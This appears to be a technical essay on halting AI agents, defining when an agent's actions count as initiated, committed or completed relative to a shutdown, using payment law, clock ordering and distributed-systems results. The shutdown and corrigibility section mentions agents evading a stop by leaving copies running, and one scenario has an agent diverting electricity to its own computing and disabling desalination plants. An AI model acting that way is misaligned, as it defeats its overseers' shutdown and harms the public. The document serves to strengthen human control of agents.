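Programs and transactions finish all the time, and an operator can define completion for an agent's action by naming the systems that count. Completion is then the moment after which the action's effect will cause no further change to those systems.

If the boundary is one machine, the operator can check that no process or scheduled job from the run remains there. If it is one ledger, payment C completes when its booking becomes final. If it is one mail provider, e-mail D completes when the provider has delivered it, dropped it or given up trying to deliver it. Whatever the recipient does next is outside the boundary.

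A promise with a clear boundary can still be false. Payment C settles the next morning, so "no consequences in the settlement ledger after 10:00:00.000" is false, and stopping the agent cannot make the payment settle sooner. The operator could instead promise that everything the agent started in that ledger will reach a final state by noon the next day. Keeping that promise depends on the provider meeting the deadline.

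A narrower boundary makes the promise easier to keep but less informative. An operator could draw the boundary around the harness and truthfully report that everything had completed while payments were still settling. The operator therefore has to state in the promise which systems it covers and which changes in them count.

### Settlement finality in European law

Payment law uses similar boundaries. The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Settlement Finality Directive, covers systems that banks and similar institutions use to pay each other or transfer securities. It mainly deals with the insolvency of one of those institutions. Insolvency proceedings resemble a halt because the directive defines them as measures that suspend or limit transfers or payments.

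The directive's cut-off is the moment an order enters the system, as defined by the system's own rules. An order that entered before the insolvency proceedings opened remains enforceable, even if the money moves afterwards. An order that entered later is enforceable only if the system carried it out on the same business day and the operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known of the insolvency when the order became irrevocable.

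European lawmakers chose to let orders already in the system finish, because undoing them could spread one bank's failure to others. Someone who halts an agent often wants to stop actions that are already under way. But the people who receive an agent's payments also rely on them, so it isn't obvious that a halt should undo everything that can still be undone.

Under the directive, an order becomes irrevocable at a separate moment defined by the system's rules. From then on, neither a participant nor a third party may revoke it. This differs from commit because the system may still be able to drop an order after the sender has lost the right to cancel it.

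AMI-SeCo (2024), an advisory group chaired by the European Central Bank (ECB), adds the moment when the entries in the accounts become irrevocable and enforceable. The directive has no rule for this moment. On T2S, a shared European platform for settling securities trades, an order enters the system when the platform or a securities depository validates it. Once the platform has matched the buyer's instruction with the seller's, neither side can cancel alone. The transfer becomes final only when the account entries are made. By contrast, the guidelines for TARGET2, a payment system run by the euro area's central banks, put entry, irrevocability and final settlement at the same moment.

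For payment C, the directive covers the bank's order to the settlement system but not the firm's earlier instruction to the bank, because the firm is a customer of the bank and not a participant in the system. If the bank sends its order in an evening batch, entry, irrevocability and final settlement all come after the halt, even though the bank had already committed to the payment at 09:59:58.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive, with a separate article for each of the three moments. The regulation would make settlement final when the parties' obligations have ended "in an unconditional and irrevocable manner". The proposal had not become law by August 2026, when Parliament's amendments appeared (MLex, *EU settlement-finality overhaul amendments unveiled by European Parliament*, 2026).

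Disputes can continue even after final settlement. A recital in the European Commission text preserves claims for recovery after fraud or a technical error, as long as those claims do not revoke the order within the system. If the accounts agent paid a supplier twice, both payments could be final and the firm could still sue to get one back.

In its April 2026 opinion on the proposal, the ECB pointed out that the moment of final settlement depends on national laws about the transfer of ownership, which differ between member states. On some distributed ledgers, where many computers keep a shared record, a transfer only becomes steadily less likely to be reversed. The proposal would require "deterministic" finality from such systems, and the ECB asked for a clearer distinction between the legal and the technical requirements.

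### Payment orders in American law

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, governs many transfers between businesses in the United States. It treats a payment as a chain of orders, from the firm to its bank and from that bank onwards. In New York's version, given in the New York State Senate's *Funds Transfer-Definitions*, the transfer is "completed" when the supplier's bank accepts an order for the supplier's benefit, regardless of what the supplier does with the money.

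The New York State Senate's *Acceptance of Payment Order* defines acceptance differently for the two banks. The firm's bank accepts an order by executing it, which means sending its own order to carry it out. The supplier's bank accepts when it pays the supplier, notifies the supplier of the order or the credit, or receives full payment for the order, whichever comes first. It can also accept by doing nothing, if the money to cover the order is available when the next business day opens and the bank doesn't reject the order in time.

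Suppose payment C falls under these rules and the firm's bank executed the order at 09:59:58. The transfer would normally complete the next morning, when the supplier's bank receives the money. But if that bank told the supplier at four o'clock this afternoon that the money was available, the transfer would complete then, before settlement.

The timing affects what the operator can still cancel. Under *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025), a sender can cancel an order if notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before acceptance. After acceptance, the bank has to agree, unless the transfer system's rules allow cancellation without its consent. The firm's bank has already sent its own order for C, so the bank would have to cancel that order too.

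Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, cancelling it requires both the bank's agreement and a recognised ground. The payment must have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: sending a duplicate, paying someone who was not entitled to the money, or paying too much. A duplicate from a faulty retry could qualify, but the operator's later decision to halt the agent would not.

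A completed transfer may deliver slightly less than the supplier's invoice amount, because banks along the way may deduct charges. Under *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-406* (Public.Law), the law treats the supplier as having received the full amount unless the firm refuses a demand to make up those charges. A refusal after completion can therefore affect whether the payment cleared the whole debt.

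| Moment for payment C | When it comes |
|---|---|
| The firm's bank executes the order, and so accepts it under Article 4A | 09:59:58 |
| The bank's order enters a settlement system under the EU directive | When the system's rules say, possibly that evening |
| The sender can no longer revoke that order under the EU directive | When the system's rules say |
| The supplier's bank accepts, completing the transfer under Article 4A | Normally next morning, or earlier if it notifies the supplier of available funds |
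| The booking becomes final | Next morning |
| The supplier ships the goods and others react | Outside both laws' definitions |

The two laws would not normally govern the same payment. But under either, an operator who says that C "completed before the halt" is probably wrong, unless "completed" means only that the call returned.

### Effects designed to outlast the agent

Some tool calls are meant to keep causing changes. Suppose that at 09:40 the accounts agent set up a standing order to pay the landlord on the first of every month, with no end date. The call returned and the bank stored the order well before the halt, but the bank will still pay the landlord every month.

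If a standing order keeps making payments after a halt, it breaks a promise that nothing commits after the halt, because each payment commits on its own date. It doesn't break a promise about initiation, because the operator's side sends nothing more. Drawing the boundary around the bank doesn't set an end point, since the payments continue until someone cancels the order or the account runs out of money.

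Under American payment law, the operator can still cancel next month's payment if each monthly payment counts as a separate order to the firm's bank, because the bank cannot accept an order before its execution date. But if the firm and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it unless the bank agrees otherwise. An operator who halts the agent by revoking its bank credentials should therefore keep another way to authenticate a cancellation.

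Under the same New York State Senate text, a sender's death does not revoke an order unless the bank knows of the death and has a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. Halting an agent is similar, since the bank has no reason to stop paying the landlord when the agent stops. The law also cancels any order that a bank has not accepted by the close of the fifth business day after its execution or payment date. Few other services that agents use are likely to have a default like that, so operators would benefit from giving every standing instruction an end date.

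Programs that an agent launches are harder to deal with than standing orders, because they can take new actions. If the agent started a program on a rented cloud server at 09:30, that program might send e-mails, place orders or start further programs. The operator may have to ask the cloud provider to stop it. A sub-agent raises the same problem, because it can make new calls.

The program's code may not show when it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A fixed end time avoids the problem, because a program that the cloud provider will kill at noon won't run past noon, whatever its code does. Its effects elsewhere can still continue after it stops.

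### Shutdown and what the agent leaves behind

Research on AI shutdown has approached this problem through the agent's design. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite incentives to resist. They study utility functions (mathematical descriptions of an agent's preferences) meant to make the agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, while giving it no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

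*Corrigibility* also requires the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any subsystem the agent creates and to modified versions of itself. Otherwise an agent could obey the button and still leave a copy running elsewhere. None of the proposals the paper examines had been shown to meet all the requirements, and it leaves the problem open.

An operator can handle part of this in the harness without solving the problem of the agent's goals. The harness can block any program it can't stop and keep a list of those it launches. This works only if every launch goes through the harness, and it wouldn't cover the landlord's standing order, which is an instruction held by a bank, not a subsystem of the agent.

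In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability, a property with three conditions. The agent must be obedient, meaning it shuts down with probability 1 whenever the human asks. It must ensure vigilance, meaning the human asks whenever the expected utility of letting it continue is negative. It must also be cautious, which roughly means that shutting it down does no harm.

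Caution is the condition that matters most for completion. It allows consequences to continue after the halt as long as they are acceptable, which is more realistic than requiring that there be none. It also has to guide the agent's actions before the halt, because the model gets no turn afterwards to clean up.

Suppose the accounts agent is moving the firm to a new insurer. It could cancel the old policy before or after buying the new one. If the halt comes between the two calls, the harness can block the second call in either case, and the operator can truthfully say that the agent initiated nothing after the halt. But if the agent cancelled first, the firm has no insurance until somebody notices, whereas if it bought first, the firm pays for two policies for a while.

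## What "after the halt" means

A moment in an action can fall before or after a halt only if the halt is also a single moment. For the accounts agent, we have used 10:00:00.000, when the harness accepted the stop. But stopping an agent involves several events, often on different machines. Suppose the operator presses a button on a web page, and the harness sends its requests through three workers.

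| Event | Time | Payment B, counting from this event |
|---|---|---|
| The operator presses stop | 09:59:59.700 | Initiation and commit both come after |
| The harness accepts the stop | 10:00:00.000 | Initiation before, commit after |
| The stop reaches the workers | 10:00:00.010 to 10:00:00.060 | Initiation before, commit after |
| The last worker stops | 10:00:00.120 | Initiation before, commit after |
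| The screen tells the operator | 10:00:00.350 | Initiation and commit both come before |

Depending on the starting event, payment B breaks a promise about initiation, breaks only a promise about commit, or breaks neither.

### Choosing the halt point

The operator remembers pressing stop, but the harness can't act on the press until it receives it. Some presses never take effect. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The child can press anything on the screen, but the system doesn't accept a stop from someone without permission.

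If "after the halt" means after the last worker stops, a promise that no worker sends anything after the halt guarantees almost nothing. Any harness would keep that promise, even one whose workers take an hour to stop. They could take that long because a runtime like *Agentao* passes a cancellation only to tools that support it, and other tools may run until they finish.

Khan counts from the moment the caller observes the stop. This suits a test of what users experience, and the moment matters to the operator, who may start repairing the accounts by hand once the screen shows a stop. But a promise based on that moment is easier to keep if the harness reports the stop late. If the harness waited until 10:00:00.350 to report it, payment B could commit first without breaking the promise.

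Acceptance is the best choice for the halt point. It is a single event in software that the operator controls, and the harness can log it in the same list as the requests it sends. The promise should state a maximum delay between press and acceptance, or a harness could delay acceptance indefinitely. Acceptance also has to take effect for every worker at once. Otherwise, in the timeline above, a worker that hasn't yet received the stop could send payment A at 10:00:00.030. The harness can keep the halt in a shared record that workers must check as part of sending, or it can pause all the workers first and record acceptance only when each has confirmed.

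### When two clocks disagree

The harness records when the halt occurred and the bank records when it accepted payment B, so the two times come from different clocks. Suppose the harness's clock is right and the bank's is 300 milliseconds slow.

| Event | Correct time | Time in the log | Whose log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness sends B | 09:59:59.900 | 09:59:59.900 | Harness |
| The harness accepts the stop | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.000 | Harness |
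| B reaches the bank | 10:00:00.150 | 09:59:59.850 | Bank |
| The bank accepts B | 10:00:00.200 | 09:59:59.900 | Bank |
| The reply reaches the harness | 10:00:00.450 | 10:00:00.450 | Harness |

The bank accepted B 200 milliseconds after the halt, but the timestamps in the two logs put the acceptance 100 milliseconds before it. An operator who merged the logs and sorted them by time would tell the finance director, in good faith, that no payment had committed after the halt.

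A careful auditor would notice that B seems to reach the bank 50 milliseconds before the harness sent it. A smaller clock error would not produce this contradiction. If the bank's clock were 240 milliseconds slow, its log would show B arriving at 09:59:59.910 and the bank accepting it at 09:59:59.960. Both times look plausible, but the order of the halt and the commit would still be wrong.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for running agents across many machines, suggests treating a timestamp as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the largest likely error. Timestamps can order two events only if their intervals don't overlap. With an error of up to 300 milliseconds, the bank's record puts B's acceptance between 09:59:59.600 and 10:00:00.200. That interval includes the halt, so the record can't establish which came first. Payment C came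 before the halt, since its interval ends at 09:59:58.300.

Another approach, described in *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026), is to estimate how likely each order is. Each machine uses repeated synchronisation to estimate the distribution of its clock's error, and comparing two timestamps then gives the probability that one event came first. If the bank's clock were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 600 milliseconds slow, there would be a five-in-six chance that B committed after the halt. That probability could help an investigator, but it can't guarantee that nothing committed after the halt.

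### Lamport's happened-before relation

Some events have an order that doesn't depend on any clock. The bank must have received payment B after the harness sent it, whatever the logs show. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, built a definition of order on this idea. It covers systems of separate processes that exchange messages, where each process has its own sequence of events. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

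- *a* comes before *b* in the same process.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- Some third event links them, so that *a* → *x* and *x* → *b*.

If neither event happened before the other, Lamport calls them concurrent, meaning that neither could have influenced the other through the system's messages. Concurrent events need not have occurred at the same instant.

The harness sent B before it accepted the stop, so the sending happened before the halt. It also happened before the bank accepted B, which is B's commit, because the bank had to receive B first. But no message sent by the harness after the halt reached the bank before the commit, and no message sent by the bank after the commit reached the harness before the halt. The halt and the commit are therefore concurrent.

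Payment C's commit, by contrast, happened before the halt however wrong the bank's clock was, because the bank's reply had already reached the harness.

### Sequence numbers and their limits

Lamport also describes logical clocks, which are counters that assign a number to each event. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the attached value. If *a* → *b*, *a* always has the lower number.

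The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the harness sends B as event 40 and accepts the stop as event 41. The bank receives B as event 41 on its own counter and accepts it as event 42, so the commit has a higher number than the halt. If the harness had logged three other events between sending B and accepting the stop, the halt would be event 44 and the commit would still be event 42. The commit would then have the lower number, although nothing at the bank had changed.

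Communication outside the system can also make the recorded order wrong. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The second request can get the lower number because the computers have no record of the call. Similarly, if an operator halts an agent and then phones the bank to block payments, the block could get a lower number than the halt. One of Lamport's remedies is for the caller to read out the first request's number, so that the second can be given a higher one.

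The other remedy is to synchronise the physical clocks closely enough. Message order and clock order agree if ε/(1 − κ) ≤ μ, where ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, κ is the largest fractional error in a clock's speed (about one in a million for a typical crystal clock), and μ is a time shorter than any message takes to travel between processes. Payment B takes 250 milliseconds to reach the bank, so if no message is faster, the clocks may differ by just under that. An error of 300 milliseconds exceeds the limit, which is why B seemed to arrive before it left. But even clocks within the limit can give the wrong order for the halt and B's commit, because no message connects those events.

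A vector clock, which is a more detailed counter, doesn't solve this. It keeps one count for every process and recovers the happened-before relation exactly, but *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) distinguishes that relation from real-time order, meaning whether one operation finished before another began. Payment B committed after the halt in real time, but the messages don't show that.

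Sequence numbers are still safer than timestamps when one system assigns them all. If the harness numbers the halt and every request it sends in one log, any request with a higher number than the halt was sent after it, even if both happened in the same millisecond. Joshi recommends counting requests this way when testing a stop, because a test that relies on timestamps can count a request as late when it arrived in the same millisecond as the stop.

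Entry numbers from different systems' logs can't be compared to find the order of events. If the halt is entry 41 in the harness's log and payment B is entry 9,312 in the bank's, either could have happened first. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare events in separate systems only through causal links, such as a message that one system sends and the other records. If the bank logs a halt notice in the same list as its payments, the list shows which payments the bank accepted before the notice. It doesn't show which of those payments came before the halt itself, because the notice took time to arrive.

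When no causal link connects the commit and the halt, and their clock intervals overlap, the operator should assume that the commit may have come after the halt. Causal order does not determine which came first in such cases, and sorting by timestamp can put them in the wrong order.

### Three guarantees, stated formally

Let *H* be the halt point. An action *a* has an initiation *i*(*a*), a commit *c*(*a*) and a completion *f*(*a*), with *i*(*a*) ≤ *c*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*a*). These are points in real time, whether or not anyone can observe them. An action that never commits has no *c*(*a*) or *f*(*a*). If an effect never finishes, as in a standing order with no end date, *f*(*a*) counts as later than any halt. Each retry and each deletion in a bulk request counts as a separate action.

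- **G1, no initiation after the halt:** no action has *i*(*a*) > *H*.
- **G2, no commit after the halt:** no action has *c*(*a*) > *H*.
- **G3, no completion after the halt:** no action has *f*(*a*) > *H*, within a stated boundary.

The in-flight set, *F*(*H*), contains every action with *i*(*a*) ≤ *H* that has neither committed nor been refused by time *H*. For the accounts agent, it contains payment B and e-mail D. It also contains request E, unless the receiver had already acted on E or refused it.

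The harness can't find this set by listing its unanswered calls. Such a list would include B and E but miss D, because the mail service has already replied to it. The list might also wrongly include E, if E had committed and only the reply was lost.

G2 depends on what happens to this set. Suppose an action commits after *H*. If it was also initiated after *H*, it breaks G1. Otherwise, it was initiated at or before *H* but had not yet committed. Assuming that a refusal is final, the receiver had not refused it either, so it was in flight at *H*. Therefore, if G1 holds and nothing in the in-flight set ever commits, G2 holds.

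The second condition is strictly necessary, since any in-flight action that commits must do so after the halt. G1 is necessary in practice. If the harness sent payment A after the halt and the bank refused it, the operator would break G1 but not G2. But G1 is the only way for the operator to prevent late commits from new requests without relying on an outside party such as the bank. The operator may have no similar control over in-flight actions, particularly with a black-box tool.

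G3 implies G2, because an action that commits after *H* can't have completed by *H*. G3 also requires every action that committed earlier to have completed by *H*. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity returns over days. G3 fails for any boundary that includes the water supply, even if the halt prevents every further request and commit.

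The table shows how the five requests fare, with the bank's settlement records and the mail service as the boundary for G3.

| Request | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment A, withheld | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Payment A, sent after the halt | Fails | Fails if the bank accepts it | Fails if the bank accepts it |
| Payment B | Holds | Fails at 10:00:00.200 | Fails |
| Payment C | Holds | Holds | Fails next morning |
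| E-mail D | Holds | Fails at 10:30, unless the service drops it | Fails, unless the service drops it |
| Request E, not resent | Holds | Unknown | Unknown |

### What state a halted agent is in

The guarantees limit what may happen after the halt, but an operator also needs to know what state the agent stopped in. Programmers debugging software across several machines faced this question long before AI agents. A halt command can't reach every process at once, so in the algorithm from *Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs* (Miller and Choi, 1988), the first process to halt sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels and then stops. Any process that receives a new marker does the same. Each marker carries a sequence number so that processes can ignore markers left over from an earlier halt.

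The processes stop at different times, but no process's halted state happened before another's. The state of each process and the undelivered messages in each channel together form a consistent picture of the whole program. For an agent, a record of the halt should therefore list the requests still in transit as well as what each worker was doing.

Miller and Choi also noticed that a marker can't reach a process that only sends messages. They added a debugger process with a direct channel to and from every other process. An agent's background script may similarly report results without listening for instructions, so the harness needs its own way to stop it.

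Their algorithm works because every process takes part. If the bank were one of the processes, it would halt when its first marker arrived. Each channel delivers messages in order, so payment B would reach the bank before the harness's marker, and the bank could accept it before halting. If another process's marker arrived first, B would stay undelivered in its channel. Either way, the halted state would show what had happened to B. But the real bank serves many customers and doesn't stop when one customer's agent does, so a record made by the harness alone can list B only as sent.

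Termination detection is the problem of determining when a distributed computation has finished. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) defines termination as the state in which every process is passive and no message is in transit. The second condition is needed because a message can make a passive process active again. For example, an agent's workers might all be idle while a task for one of them is still in transit.

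Safra's algorithm checks this by passing a token around the processes, each of which forwards it only when passive. Each process counts the messages it has sent minus those it has received, and the token adds up the counts. A total of zero suggests that nothing is in transit, but the token can record a message's receipt and miss its sending, and the resulting −1 can cancel out a different message that is still in transit. A process that has received a message since the token's last visit therefore marks the token as unreliable, and the token has to go round again. The algorithm announces termination only after the computation has terminated, so an agent's report that "everything has stopped" should come later than the halt point.

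The version by Fokkink and colleagues also handles crashes. It can ignore a message in transit from a crashed process once the receiver knows about the crash, because the receiver will not act on the message. But a payment order sent to a bank remains valid even if the harness that sent it crashes a moment later.

Termination can also hold while an effect is still to come. At 10:15 every process in the accounts agent may be idle with no message in transit, but the mail service will still send e-mail D at 10:30. Zhu and Wang note that scheduled triggers and prepared operations at outside providers can commit when all the agent's processes are idle.

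Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, studied how to replace parts of a running system safely. In their model, a passive component still responds to others but starts no transactions of its own. A quiescent component is passive and has no transaction in progress or about to begin. A component must be quiescent and disconnected from the others before it can be deleted.

An agent that keeps G1 is passive in roughly this sense from the halt point on, but it isn't quiescent while payment B awaits a reply. If the operator deletes the harness at 10:00:00.100, nothing can receive the bank's reply, and B's outcome becomes unknown, like request E's. The operator should therefore keep enough of the harness running to receive replies, even though the harness must not send new requests.

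Zhu and Wang adapt quiescence to an agent's authority to cause effects outside its own software. Their verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence that the withdrawn authority can no longer produce a new commitment. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still live, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing. The verifier doesn't treat a missing answer as success, however long it waits, so if only request E is unresolved, the result stays "indeterminate" until the receiver provides evidence of what happened to it.

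## Why stopping the agent cannot rule out later commits

An operator who controls the harness can keep G1, the promise that nothing leaves the operator's side after the halt. G2, the promise that nothing commits after the halt, also depends on requests that left earlier. If an outside service only takes requests and returns replies, no program on the operator's side can guarantee G2. The argument has four premises:

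1. A request may be in transit when the halt comes.
2. The receiver acts on a request when it arrives, without consulting anything the operator controls.
3. The request doesn't expire, and there is no known limit on how long it can be on its way.
4. The operator can't recall the request with certainty.

Payment B is in transit at 10:00:00.000. The operator has no sure way to take it back, and it can still arrive at any later time. When it does, the bank will treat it like any other payment and accept it if the account holds enough money. The operator therefore can't guarantee that B won't commit after the halt.

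### Two runs that look the same

The harness can't guarantee G2 by accepting the stop later. It would have to stop sending requests when the operator presses the button, then wait to accept the stop until no earlier request can still take effect. Two possible runs involving request E show why it can't tell when that wait is over.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request E | The network loses it | The network delays it |
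| What the harness receives | Nothing | Nothing |
| When the harness accepts the stop | Time *T* | Time *T* |
| What happens after *T* | Nothing | E arrives and commits |

*T* is the moment when the harness stops waiting in run 1, which could be a second or a week after the operator presses stop. Because delay has no limit, there is a run 2 in which E arrives after *T*. The harness receives the same inputs in both runs until *T*, so it also accepts the stop at *T* in run 2, and E commits after the halt.

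Waiting longer only makes *T* later, and a longer delay can still outlast it. Choosing the waiting time at random doesn't help, because the same random choice can come up in both runs. Asking the bank about E doesn't help either, because in both runs the bank will truthfully answer that it has no such payment. The harness could avoid the late commit by never accepting the stop in run 1, but then it would never halt.

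The argument shows only that a late commit is possible. If nearly all of a bank's requests arrive within a second, a commit should rarely occur after a harness has waited a minute. An operator can measure and report how often this happens, but a low rate doesn't guarantee that no late commit will occur.

### The Two Generals problem

Comparing two runs that look alike to one party is also the main step in the much older proof about the two generals problem. Two armies camp in separate valleys and can take a city only if they attack together. Their generals communicate by messenger, and the defenders may capture any messenger. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975, with gangsters in place of generals, and Gray gave it its present name in 1978.

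Suppose some fixed plan of messages led both generals to attack. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so that general will attack even if the defenders capture the messenger. The other general must then also attack without the message, because a correct plan never lets one army attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on until none are left. The generals would then have to attack together without communicating, which they can't do if they began with no plan to attack.

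In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct plan the attack must be common knowledge, meaning that both generals know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* describes their result that, where communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any communication.

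Halting an agent is easier than the generals' problem in one respect, because the operator needs only to know that E can no longer commit and doesn't need common knowledge with the bank. No number of delivered messages is enough for the generals, but the operator needs only one reply from the bank saying that it has refused E for good, even if the bank never learns that the reply arrived. That reply may never come, however, so a harness that waits for it may wait forever.

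### What it costs to remove a premise

An operator can avoid the argument's conclusion by making one of its premises false, but each way of doing so delays the halt, depends on the outside service, or does both.

The harness can remove the first premise by waiting for replies before it accepts the stop. The wait for payment B is short because its reply arrives at 10:00:00.450, but request E may never get a reply. E-mail D already has a reply, but the harness would still have to wait until 10:30 for a report that the mail service had sent or dropped the message. If the operator sets a time limit on the wait, run 2 becomes possible again.

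The second premise fails if the bank checks for a halt before it accepts a payment. Suppose the bank keeps a list of halted runs and the harness sends the bank a halt notice at 10:00:00.000. If the notice takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, as B did, it reaches the bank 50 milliseconds after the bank has accepted B. The harness would therefore have to treat the halt as starting only when the bank confirms that the run is on the list. If the network fails, that confirmation may never arrive.

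The bank could instead query the operator's system before each payment. But an answer of "not halted" may be out of date by the time it reaches the bank, so the harness couldn't accept a stop while such an answer was outstanding. The bank would also have to build and run either kind of check.

An expiry time removes the third premise. If each payment is valid for two seconds, B expires at 10:00:01.900. A bank whose clock is up to 300 milliseconds slow might still accept B until 10:00:02.200, so the harness would have to delay accepting the stop until then. The bank must check the expiry time when it commits the payment, because a request can arrive in time and then sit in a queue. An expiry time will also make the bank refuse some legitimate payments when the network is slow. But the harness doesn't need to receive anything and can wait out the two seconds even if the connection is dead,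 so this is the only one of the four remedies that limits how long a halt can take.

The fourth premise fails if the bank gives an authoritative answer to a cancellation. To be authoritative, "cancelled" must mean that the payment will never commit, even if the original request arrives later. A bank that looks for E, finds nothing and keeps no record of the cancellation could still accept E a minute later. Cancellation suits e-mail D, because the mail service has half an hour to act on it. It comes too late for payment B, and the bank can only reply that it has already accepted the payment. The answer to a cancellation can also be lost, and the harness then knows the outcome of neither the original action nor the cancellation.

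### When a crash interrupts an operation

Strict linearizability, a property from storage research that Aguilera and Frølund defined in 2003, is close to what the finance director expects. It requires a write interrupted by a computer crash to take effect before the crash or never, whereas linearizability alone sets no deadline. *Robust Shared Objects for Non-Volatile Main Memory* (Berryhill, Golab and Tripunitara, 2015) explains that strict linearizability treats the crash as a reply to the interrupted call, either successful or unsuccessful.

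In their example, a process stores the value 1, begins to store 2, crashes, recovers and reads 2. Strict linearizability allows this because the second write could have taken effect just before the crash. If one read after the crash returned 1 and a later read returned 2 with no new write in between, the interrupted write would have taken effect after the crash, which strict linearizability does not allow.

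Aguilera and Frølund proved that under this requirement, strict linearizability, no wait-free construction can build a memory cell with several readers out of cells that have one reader each. Wait-free means that every operation finishes in a finite number of its own steps, whatever the other processes do. As Berryhill and colleagues explain, the writer can make the new value visible to everyone only through a series of separate steps, so a crash partway through leaves some readers with the new value and others with the old one. If a reader with the old value reads first and one with the new value reads later, the write appears to take effect after the crash, which strict linearizability forbids. Ordinary linearizability permits a wait-free construction.

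In practice, a system can achieve strict linearizability if operations are allowed to abort, so the proof doesn't rule it out for a bank. *FAB* (Saito, Frølund and colleagues, 2004) describes a disk array that keeps copies of each block of data on several small machines called bricks. To write a block, a coordinator first sends the bricks a timestamp and then, if a majority accept it, sends the new data. If the coordinator crashes during the second step, the new data may have reached only one brick.

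The next read that detects the unfinished write collects replies from a majority, takes the newest value among them and writes it back under a newer timestamp. Bricks that have accepted the newer timestamp reject messages with older ones, so a late message from the crashed coordinator can't change their data. A healthy request may also abort when it meets a newer one, and its sender then has to retry. According to Saito and colleagues, an algorithm must sometimes abort requests to order them properly when a coordinator may crash partway through.

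The bricks can't keep every timestamp forever, so they discard a write's timestamp ten seconds after all of them have acknowledged the write. Saito and colleagues chose that period to exceed the largest clock difference plus the longest scheduling delay. This assumes a limit on delay, but under the third premise there is no such limit for an agent's requests.

Strict linearizability is still weaker than G2, because it constrains only what readers can observe. In FAB, the first read after a crash may determine whether the interrupted write counts, and the result can depend on which bricks respond. If the read returns the new value, most bricks receive that value only after the crash, but to every reader the write appears to have happened before it. A bank that worked this way could decide at noon to honour request E and record it as a payment made before ten. Its ledger would be consistent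 even though the payment committed at noon.

Berryhill and colleagues also describe a weaker property, persistent atomicity, which lets an interrupted operation take effect at any time before the same process starts its next one. A halted agent never starts another operation, so persistent atomicity sets no deadline for its interrupted operation to take effect.

Late writes are also a problem when administrators remove a misbehaving client from a storage system. In *Byzantine Clients Rendered Harmless*, Liskov and Rodrigues (2005) call a write "lurking" if the client launched it before being removed but it takes effect afterwards, possibly with an accomplice's help. In their design, a client must prove that it has finished its previous write before the servers will approve the next. This limits lurking writes to one in the basic protocol and two in a faster version. Servers can reduce the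 number to zero by first agreeing on the client's last write, but without a limit on delay, there is no guarantee of how long that agreement will take.

An operator can use the same idea without the bank's help by limiting the agent to one unanswered write at a time. G2 could still fail, but for at most one request. This works only if a reply means the service has committed or refused the action, which isn't true of e-mail D.

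### Acting on an unknown outcome

Once the agent has stopped, somebody still has to decide what to do about request E. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) analyses this kind of decision by separating events in the world from what the runtime has observed. An attempt to pay and the resulting payment are events. The runtime's observation of an attempt can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

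A runtime that acts without knowing whether a request succeeded can retry it, proceed as though it had succeeded, or compensate for it. Suppose E pays a supplier's invoice. The table applies these three choices to E. It also includes the case where E is still in transit, which Trofimov and Novikov don't treat separately.

| What happened to E | Retry | Proceed as though paid | Compensate with a refund |
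|---|---|---|---|
| It committed, but the reply went missing | The firm pays twice | Correct | The refund offsets a real payment |
| It never arrived | The firm pays once | The supplier receives nothing | The supplier refunds money it never received |
| It is still in transit | The firm pays twice if E arrives | Correct if E arrives | The refund may come before the payment |

Trofimov and Novikov call the three errors a duplicated effect, a missing committed effect and an orphaned compensation. They count an unconditional refund as an error even when it turns out to be right, because the runtime issued it without evidence. A refund tool that first checks whether the payment happened avoids the error, even if the tool never reports the result to the runtime.

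Database transactions can also be in doubt, but only until the participants' recovery protocol settles them. An outside tool runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool provides a durable acknowledgement, a way to check the status, a compensating action that checks whether the original took effect, or a safe way to repeat the request.

Repeating the request after a halt can cause the effect that the halt should have prevented, even with an idempotency key. A status check is safer, although a reply of "no such payment" isn't final while E may still be in transit. The operator can also leave E marked as unknown. Trofimov and Novikov note that waiting avoids the three errors but leaves the task unresolved. An unresolved task is easier to accept for a halted agent, which has no next step, than for a running one.

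### Effects that outlive a cancelled task

Trofimov and Novikov list five further errors that can occur even when the runtime knows the outcome of every call. In one example, an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both calls succeed, but together the bookings exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

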